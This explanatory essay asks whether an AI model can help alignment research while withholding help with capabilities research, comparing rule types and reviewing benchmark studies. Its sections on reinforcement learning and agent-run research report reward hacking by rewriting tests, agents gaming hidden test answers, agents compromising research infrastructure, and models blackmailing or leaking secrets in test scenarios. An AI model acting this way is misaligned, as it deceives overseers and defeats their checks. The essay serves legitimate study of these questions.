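# Can an AI model help alignment research while withholding help with capabilities research?

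## Why a developer might help one kind of AI research and not the other

AI companies use their own language models to do a growing share of AI research, and they sell access to those models to researchers elsewhere. A developer might therefore want a model that helps freely with research that tries to make AI safe but holds back on research that would make AI more powerful. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, attempted something like this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. This is hard because the two kinds of research share code, tools and often people.

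### What research help from a model consists of

Most of the help comes from agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a code editor and a command line, to work through a task in many steps. An agent reads the existing code, changes it, runs it, looks at the result and tries again. A researcher who wants to test an idea can describe the experiment in a paragraph and leave the agent to write the code, start the run, watch for crashes and plot the results.

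OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides this work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI's researchers used agents more in every phase in August than in January. Code was the largest category of agents' output at the start of the year, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown noticeably. High-level planning remains a tiny part of the output. Agents have also affected daily work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

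Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar example. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, while a person would have been expected to take two or three days.

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so the increase may only reflect researchers learning what to delegate. Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under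 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings used in the estimate came from Claude itself.

Performance is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring training runs but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a finished model efficiently.

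### The fields and their methods

Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper. Its most expensive branch is frontier model development, the building of the most capable models, including their pretraining, training infrastructure and chips. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Safety research includes alignment research as well as interpretability, safeguards against misuse, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

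Five methods come up constantly in arguments about where one field stops and another starts.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model. The model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning both to make a model better at mathematics and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

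A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error will fall as developers add computing power, data or model size. Researchers fit it to small training runs and extrapolate to larger ones. In the simplest form, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same proportion, so before paying for a very expensive run, a company can estimate how much it will reduce the error.

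An evaluation is a standard test of what a model can do or tends to do. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and bug report, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. A safety researcher might build an evaluation with a similar setup to count how often a model lies about its work.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers look for the internal patterns that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning, and try to use those patterns to explain the model's answers.

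### The case for withholding

The argument for a model that helps selectively rests on three premises:

1. AI models speed up AI research.
2. How dangerous AI becomes depends on whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities.
3. A developer can use its model to speed up safety research without speeding up capabilities research to the same degree.

If all three are true, a developer that wants to reduce the danger has a reason to help freely with alignment research and limit its help with capabilities research.

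The claim that models speed up AI research is the best supported of these, though the evidence has gaps. The main outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. The speedup seems recent. In June, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, that it did not observe a sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI.

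But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a small case of withholding help with capabilities research. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on agent use, because researchers will spend more of their time on the steps that agents do worst, and because experiments need computing power however quickly an agent writes them.

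Made-up numbers help illustrate the premise about keeping pace. Suppose that, at the current speed of research, a dangerous capability is three years away and the safeguard it calls for is two years away, so the safeguard arrives with a year to spare. If a model doubles the speed of capabilities research alone, the capability arrives after eighteen months and the safeguard is six months late. If the model doubles the speed of safety research alone, the margin grows to two years. If it doubles both, the safeguard still comes first, but the margin shrinks to six months. A developer whose model helps both kinds of research equally therefore leaves less time for whatever does not speed up, such as legislation or careful human review.

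The calculation is crude because researchers often cannot test a safeguard properly until some model has the capability in question, so they cannot do all of the safety work early. A safeguard also does no good if a company declines to use it. But developers themselves express the underlying worry. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened its controls.

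Anthropic's worry is narrower than the general one about pace, because it concerns other companies. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it restricted Fable 5's help with frontier model development because that help might speed up developers who build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". But a restriction on customers does not slow the company that imposes it, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026.

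### Whether the two kinds of help come apart

The remaining premise, that a developer can speed up one field without the other, is the doubtful one, and it is the question here.

*LLMs for Alignment Research*, an essay from 2024, when Claude 3 was new, is an early statement of the goal. It proposes that developers treat making models "more useful for safety research than capabilities research" as a safety priority, both for models sold to the public and for those inside the laboratories. The essay complains that models at the time were more useful for capabilities research. They wrote junk code, but a user could keep pointing out the errors until the code worked. On technical safety questions, they produced only "garbage", agreeing with whatever the researcher proposed and summarising it back.

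This was one person's impression, and the essay acknowledges that it concerned a particular branch of the field, close to mathematical philosophy. A reader replied that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics. I think this is a stronger objection than it may seem, because a model that is good at ordinary machine learning will help anyone who does it, for whatever purpose.

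The essay's remedies all add help for safety research. It suggests pairing safety researchers with engineers who build tools for them, and having experts correct a model's answers in detail so that the model learns how researchers in the field reason. A developer can do both without refusing anyone help. Withholding instead reduces help with capabilities research, and a developer could use either approach or both.

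Models have since become much better at alignment research, at least where the problem comes with a score. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The floor for the score was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

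(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, with computing costs of about $18,000. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

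By comparison, Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up code that trains a small AI model, while the code still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Speeding up training code is capabilities work, while improving the supervision of a strong model is alignment work, but the agent does both in the same way: it proposes a change, runs it, reads the score and tries again. OpenAI draws the hopeful conclusion that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". By the same reasoning, an automated alignment researcher can also do capabilities research, which is a problem for anyone who wants to supply only one of them.

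### An older idea, and four places to apply it

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban on a feasible and lucrative technology would probably never stop everyone from developing it. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous, and called this differential technological development. *Differential progress*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the proposal as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) takes as its model low-emission technologies, where the timing of one innovation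 can limit the harm done by others. These writers mostly have in mind separate technologies, which a government or funder could back or discourage one at a time. A single language model can advance both hazardous and protective technologies, so its developer has to distinguish between uses of the same product.

A developer could help one kind of research and not the other in four ways. It can use a classifier, a separate program that reads each request or answer, to decide whether a safeguard applies. It can train the model itself to help with safety research and decline some capabilities research. It can keep particular knowledge out of the model, or remove it later, so that the model can help less with those subjects no matter who asks. Or it can check users' identities and purposes and lift restrictions for verified researchers.

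## Four ways to define the line: topic, purpose, effect and scale

Whichever of these methods a developer uses, it first has to decide which requests to turn away. Four simple rules are available:

- A topic rule withholds help when the subject of the request is on a list.
- A purpose rule withholds help when the user intends to make a more powerful or cheaper AI system.
- An effect rule withholds help unless the result will advance safety more than capability.
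- A scale rule withholds help when the result will go into a training run above a certain size.

### What a developer has to know to apply them

A topic rule takes the least information to apply, because the wording and code of a request usually make its subject plain. Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 is close to a topic rule, and its examples are pretraining, training infrastructure and chip design. The hard part is deciding which topics to restrict. Restricting all of reinforcement learning would cover the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, while restricting only a few narrow subjects would miss capabilities research on everything else.

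A purpose rule requires the developer to know what the user intends, which the code rarely shows. The developer can go by what the user says, the other files in the project, or who employs the user. Anthropic's consumer terms of service already contain a purpose rule, which forbids customers to develop competing products and counts training any AI model as an example. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after Fable 5's release, objects that this could cover any kind of AI research. Terms of service also restrain only customers who care about complying, which Anthropic gives as a reason for adding technical safeguards. Purposes can also be mixed, since a safety researcher may want to make a model more honest while the AI company they work for wants to increase its sales.

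An effect rule depends on the outcome of the research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that disproportionately benefit the safety of AI systems compared with their other properties. One way to make the rule exact is to measure gains in safety and capabilities in days. Let S be the number of days by which a result brings forward the safeguards that people will need, and C the number of days by which it brings forward dangerous capabilities. The developer helps if S is greater than C. When researchers did the work to improve safety, C is its spillover, the gain in capability that came with it, and the rule allows this spillover as long as it is smaller than S.

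*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that people should consider the ratio of the two effects instead of sorting research into two categories, because most practical alignment techniques have some of both. For a single yes-or-no decision with a cutoff at S = C, the ratio gives the same answer as comparing S with C directly. The ratio makes a difference when someone has to choose between projects. A project with S = 10 and C = 5 has a ratio of 2 and adds five days to the margin, while one with S = 2 and C = 0.5 has a ratio of 4 but adds only a day and a half.

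Nobody can determine S or C from a request alone, because both depend on what other people do next. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to a game in which each technology helps to unlock others, so the value of an advance depends on its place in the whole field. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* similarly argues that it matters who receives an idea and what they choose to do with it, but offers no quick way to work this out. A classifier that reads one request has almost none of this information.

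A scale rule needs one number, the amount of computation in the training run. When that figure is not public, Ren and colleagues estimate it as

6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶, a million times as many, so it is easy to place a threshold between them. But the size of a run often sits in a settings file, which the user can change after the model has finished helping. A scale rule also misses capabilities research on small models, including the small runs from which companies extrapolate to large ones.

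### The debate over human-feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known test of an effect rule, because people have had years to see its effects. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and reinforcement learning uses those predictions to score the first model's answers.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people to evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. This would work poorly when people could not judge the actions well, and he wanted a working basic version so that researchers could start on that harder problem. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which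 reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that more ambitious alignment methods need the same machinery as RLHF. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He also argued that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model exploiting its judge's mistakes, which researchers can study.

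Christiano thought the spillover was small because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later, and safety researchers were a small part of the field. He "wildly" guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Some of that speedup might even be offset later. If developers had avoided RLHF, people would have gone on underestimating what models could do, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. He preferred gradual progress because he expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study.

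In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the size of the spillover. He argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. The disagreement was partly about definitions. Habryka was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was probably happy to agree with him if investment was defined that way. But Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money went more directly towards general AI than most investment did.

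Much of this depends on whether a chatbot that had only imitated good conversations would have succeeded as well, and the evidence is thin. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with reinforcement learning against predicted preferences. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, and other readers pointed out that their training data may have differed too. Habryka cited Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, as an "economically unviable" product without RLHF, but the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was another forum member's guess.

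Another reader argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm, because they would not have. Christiano replied that most science mainly gets things done sooner and in a different way, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This reply is sound, but anyone who discounts the spillover because companies would have developed RLHF anyway must discount the safety benefit for the same reason.

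The strongest criticism, which applies however many weeks RLHF saved, comes from Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to accept, and that its success helped start a race to build superintelligent AI. He expects later alignment techniques to do the same, because each makes a more powerful system acceptable to customers. Companies therefore already have a commercial reason to pay for this work. Controls on the spread of dangerous technologies have no such market, and he thinks they will fall behind. Armies and criminals can also adapt the techniques. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the destructive power that advanced AI gives its users, which remains even if the AI obeys them.

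This changes what belongs in S. Christiano counts progress towards AI that does what its overseers want as a large gain in safety, while Nielsen counts it as a much smaller one. They could agree on every fact about ChatGPT and still disagree about whether RLHF passes an effect rule. Nielsen's case is weaker on timing, because if companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway, the early research sped up the race only a little. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* takes a position between them. It argues that RLHF is both an alignment and a capabilities technique, but that its ratio is too low because it helps more with the alignment that products need than with preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone.

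A rule based on topic, purpose or scale would probably have allowed help with RLHF in 2017. The research was not about pretraining, infrastructure or chips, its purpose was alignment, and its experiments were small by today's standards. If the critics are right, all three rules would have allowed the field's most famous case of alignment research advancing capabilities.

### Four pairs of requests

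The users in these examples are imaginary, but their requests closely resemble published research. In each pair, a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher want nearly the same code.

#### Interpretability

A safety researcher wants to know why a model sometimes ignores a document in its prompt and makes up an answer. Attention heads are the components that let a model look back at earlier text, so the researcher asks for a script that switches them off one at a time and records how much worse the model becomes at looking up a fact. An engineer who wants to build a cheaper model asks for the same script. Attention heads use a lot of memory because the model has to store information about each piece of the earlier text, and the engineer wants to know which heads the model could do without.

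Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, did what the engineer has in mind. They had a model find the value paired with a given key in a list, switched off one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how far accuracy fell. In one model they kept the top 10 of 512 heads and replaced the rest with state-space components, which compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size. After further training, the hybrid recovered about 95% of the original model's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. Earlier methods had to keep at least a quarter of the heads to do as well. The new hybrid was also five to six times more memory-efficient than comparable hybrids.

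An earlier paper, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), had already proposed both uses. It links the activity of certain attention heads to whether a model is faithful to its input or hallucinates, and suggests future research on, among other things, reducing hallucination and compressing the model's memory. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025), a paper from an interpretability workshop, says that understanding what each component does "directly informs architecture optimization".

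A topic rule treats these two users the same, whether or not interpretability is on its list of restricted topics. Under a scale rule, both get help, because the safety researcher trains nothing and Bick and colleagues worked with models of only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. A purpose rule separates them if they tell the truth. An effect rule gives no clear answer even for the safety researcher, since an engineer could use the published findings.

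People also disagree about how much interpretability research has spilled over into capabilities. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3 and Hyena, two designs for handling long texts with less computation, which drew on Anthropic's research into how attention heads work. The essay expresses doubt that such designs would become the state of the art, and a reader added that, as far as they knew, no advance of this kind had lasted as models grew. Major models have since adopted hybrid designs. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H have only one layer of standard attention for every few layers that need less computation. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that alternatives to pure attention fail at scale, though this does not show that interpretability research produced the hybrids.

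The readers also disagreed about which field gains more from a given finding. One argued that capabilities researchers would use it more, because there are more of them and their problems are easier. Another replied that this did not follow, because one more way to improve a model may add little if many already exist, while a single workable method could be very valuable in a field that has none.

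#### Evaluation

Anthropic has a test that measures how much an agent can speed up the training of a small model. Suppose a safety team wants a hundred tasks like this, each with a slow training script, correctness checks and a timer, to find out whether a new model is close to automating AI research. Its code writes the scores to a log file. A capabilities team wants to train its model to do well on the same tasks, so its code sends the scores to the training algorithm.

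Developers do train models on tasks with this structure. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks much like those in SWE-bench, except that the agent earns a reward for passing the tests.

A topic rule would probably withhold help from both teams, because both are asking about training code, and the safety team would lose a test that could warn of danger. The effect of the safety team's work depends on whether it publishes the tasks. Private tasks serve only as a measurement, but other developers can train on published ones, and a high score then no longer shows what a model can do on unfamiliar problems. A reader of Christiano's essay raised a related objection to building small demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, arguing that the more closely a demonstration resembles a future dangerous system, the more of that system's underlying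 abilities it needs.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests that check its code. Safety researchers want to prevent it because models that cheat in training may go on to deceive people elsewhere, and companies want to prevent it because a model that cheats does not learn to program.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave small language models programming problems and let them edit the tests, but never prompted them to. By the end of training, the model Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time when it could. When it could not cheat, it solved only 1.2% of the problems.

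Their fix uses interpretability. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker was taking an illegitimate shortcut, then averaged the differences in the model's internal activity across the pairs to get a direction that represented shortcuts. During training, they reduced the reward for attempts that scored above average in that direction, so the model learned less from successful cheating. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the fix cut cheating from 75.2% to 16.0% and raised the share of problems solved honestly from 14.0% to 24.5%.

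Whether this counts as a gain in capability depends on the comparison. When Phi-4-mini was trained with access to the tests, the fix raised its honest score from 1.2% to 12.0%. When Wu and Tang trained it without that access, it solved 15.2% of the problems without the fix and 15.0% with it. The fix let the model learn what cheating had kept it from learning, but added nothing where cheating was impossible. The fix's spillover could therefore be large for a company that cannot secure its tests and close to zero for one that can.

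Securing them is harder in practice than in this experiment. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that agents copied published solutions from outside the task. Its developers responded with special training data, changes to the training environment, adversarial screening and audits throughout training. The report's subtitle is "Scaling Reinforcement Learning Towards Self-Improvement", so here the anti-cheating work was part of building a more capable model. A topic rule that withholds help only with pretraining, infrastructure and chips would let an AI model help both the safety researcher and the company with this work.

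#### Scaling

A distributed training loop splits the training of a model across many chips, combines their results after each step and saves the model regularly in case something fails. A safety group can use one to pretrain a model on text without dangerous material and see whether the model ends up safer, and a company can use the same loop with different data and settings to pretrain a rival to Claude. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes safety pretraining as "quite close to the boundary" of frontier model development, and reports that safety researchers could not tell whether their work would trigger the restriction.

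A topic rule withholds help from both the safety study and the company. A scale rule works better here than in the other pairs. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a safety study of a billion-parameter model gets help and the company's trillion-parameter model does not. But some safety studies have to be large because findings from small models do not always carry over, as happened with the supervision methods that Anthropic's agents developed. A study of whether filtered training data still works in a very large model might cross the threshold. The company could also get around the rule by asking for help with a small trial run and scaling it up later.

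### False statements and timing

The purpose rule is the only one that clearly separates the two users in all four pairs, but a user can defeat it by lying. This is easy because the code is the same for either purpose, so the request may contain nothing that contradicts the lie. An agent that works inside a project for days will see more, such as the datasets and the size of the cluster, and this may expose a lie. But a user who expects such a check can split the work into small requests and leave out the revealing files.

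Users can't get around a topic rule by lying about their purpose, but they can disguise the topic, for instance by presenting a language model's training loop as part of a weather-forecasting project. They can get around a scale rule by lying about size, unless the developer can see the computers on which the code will run. Lying can also get around an effect rule if the developer has to predict the effect from the user's own description of the project.

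A developer can judge the topic and stated purpose of a request when it arrives, but it can confirm the scale only once the run has started. It can measure the effect only after other people have used the results, and even then people may disagree about it, as they have over RLHF. By that time the developer has already given or refused its help, so an effect rule is more useful for judging the other rules than for sorting requests. For example, a developer could review a year of decisions to see whether its topic list had held back capabilities research more than safety research.

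A developer could also combine rules, for example by withholding help only when the subject is pretraining infrastructure and the run is large. The model would then help the small safety study, but not the rival, with a training loop. This rule would not restrict help with architectures that need less compute or with fixes for reward hacking.

The verdicts below assume that users tell the truth, that the topic list covers pretraining, training infrastructure and chips, and that the scale threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

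| Request | Topic rule | Purpose rule | Effect rule | Scale rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank attention heads to explain made-up answers | Help | Help | Unclear, as engineers can reuse the findings | Help |
| Rank attention heads to build a cheaper model | Help | Withhold | Probably withhold | Help if the model is small |
| Write training-speed tasks to test for danger | Withhold | Help | Help if the tasks stay private | Help |
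| Write training-speed tasks to train a model on them | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Depends on the run |
| Fix reward hacking to study deception | Help | Help | Depends on who uses the fix | Help if the model is small |
| Fix reward hacking to raise coding scores | Help | Withhold | Depends on whether the tests were already secure | Depends on the run |
| Write a training loop for a small safety study | Withhold | Help | Probably help | Help |
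| Write a training loop for a rival model | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Develop RLHF in 2017 | Help | Help | Still in dispute | Help |

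## What measurements show about the overlap

Researchers have measured whether the models that do best on capability tests also do best on safety tests, which is one form of overlap between safety and capability. If they do, a company can raise its safety scores just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. Their 2024 study was the first large attempt to find out which safety tests allow it.

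### One score for capability

Ren and colleagues began with 12 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most:

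capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models from least to most safe and compared this order with the models' ranking by capabilities score. Spearman correlation, the measure they used, is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. They treated correlations under 0.40 as low.

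| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
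| GCG | Resists harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and one common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Another measure, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds together two things:

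Brier score = calibration error + c(1 − c), averaged over the answers

where c is the model's actual accuracy at a given level of confidence, and a lower score is better. Take one model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second about 0.01, purely because the second knows more.

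### What a high correlation means

A high correlation means that, among the models tested, the more capable ones usually scored better on the safety benchmark. It is good evidence that a company could raise the score without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues also suggest that safety researchers may do better to let the problems measured by such benchmarks improve as models become more capable, and work on problems that will persist.

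Ren and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in size, data and training all at once, so their study does not show that research aimed at the benchmark makes models more capable. To measure spillover, someone would have to test one model's capabilities before and after applying a safety technique. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for this kind of comparison, even though it misleads when used to compare different models.

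Alignment work can help capabilities research even when the measure it improves has a low correlation with capability. For example, a count of how often models cheat might have no correlation with capability, but the fix for reward hacking described earlier would still be useful to a company training a coding model.

Ren and colleagues are most critical of scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They argue that many of its methods are repackaged ways of improving general capability, because scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets common in the field, correlate so highly with general capability. But researchers chose these datasets because their questions are hard enough to test whether a weaker judge can get correct answers from a stronger system. A model's own score on GPQA does not measure how well anyone supervised it. The correlation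 therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that GPQA scores are not evidence of progress in oversight.

### Later measurements

The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports much of this. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of them in its main analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour matched rankings on capability tests more closely than they matched one another. The results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later.

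Models that more often refused harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, and neither tendency simply followed capability. Test format also had a large influence. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers resembled one another even when they covered different subjects, so some of the apparent distance between safety and capability may come from how researchers score the tests.

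A single correlation can also depend heavily on which models and metric are used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of agents' actions from unsafe ones. The share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 across the first nine models they tried, but at 0.16 across 20 models. Across the same 20 models, a metric that also gave credit for catching unsafe records correlated with general knowledge at 0.71. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so their smaller correlations deserve some caution.

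Wang and colleagues also tested whether models blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones behaved worse (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation was weaker among 40 models (−0.16), but there was not enough data to tell whether the relation had really changed. Models from different companies behaved differently even when they had similar knowledge scores, which suggests that a developer's choices matter. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models take dangerous actions, likewise reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability.

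*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data from Ren and colleagues for nine benchmarks with little connection to capability. Most of these also had little connection to one another, apart from three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The results above therefore do not mean that safety is a single quantity that developers can raise on its own. Work that makes a model harder to jailbreak may do nothing for its calibration.

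### Whether models help capabilities research more by default

Benchmark correlations don't show whether alignment or capabilities research gains more from a model's help. People usually claim that capabilities research does, because it has more tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) notes that agents have advanced rapidly in mathematics, coding and computer use, where a program can check an attempt accurately and with few resources. Such scores let developers train a model on the task and let an agent try hundreds of ideas and keep the best.

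*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment has fewer such tasks. A capabilities team can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment team wants to know whether a model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but cannot safely test this by giving a dangerous model that chance. The team has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal. Experts may disagree about this, and they may all be wrong in the same way.

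Mistakes are also harder to catch. An agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the errors that reviewers miss, and copies of one model may make the same error in many studies that look independent. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that a model may hide its misbehaviour, which would make progress on safety harder to measure and so perhaps harder to speed up.

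Abram Demski's 2024 essay, *LLMs for Alignment Research*, was an early complaint of this kind, but it does not support the explanation about scores very well. Demski suggests that models may have been worse at mathematical philosophy than at programming because they had seen less of it in training, or because it is harder. Demski also acknowledges that models help beginners more than experts, so the contrast might only show that Demski was a better safety researcher than programmer. The essay calls for a more systematic study.

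A direct test would give one model matched tasks from both fields and measure the time it saved on each. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI had raised productivity more in safety teams or in other teams. They recommended that companies track the difference, starting with staff surveys and tests of agents on both kinds of research. Until companies publish such figures, the claim rests mostly on the argument about scores. Experiments from 2026 support part of that argument, because agents did very well at alignment research that came with a score.

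### Alignment research done by agents

In an April 2026 test of this kind, AI agents beat two human researchers at weak-to-strong supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran the experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents trained a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a half-billion-parameter model. The team chose this problem because results could be scored, which they say is not true of most current alignment research.

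The agents also exploited the score. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak supervisor. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. When they tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise.

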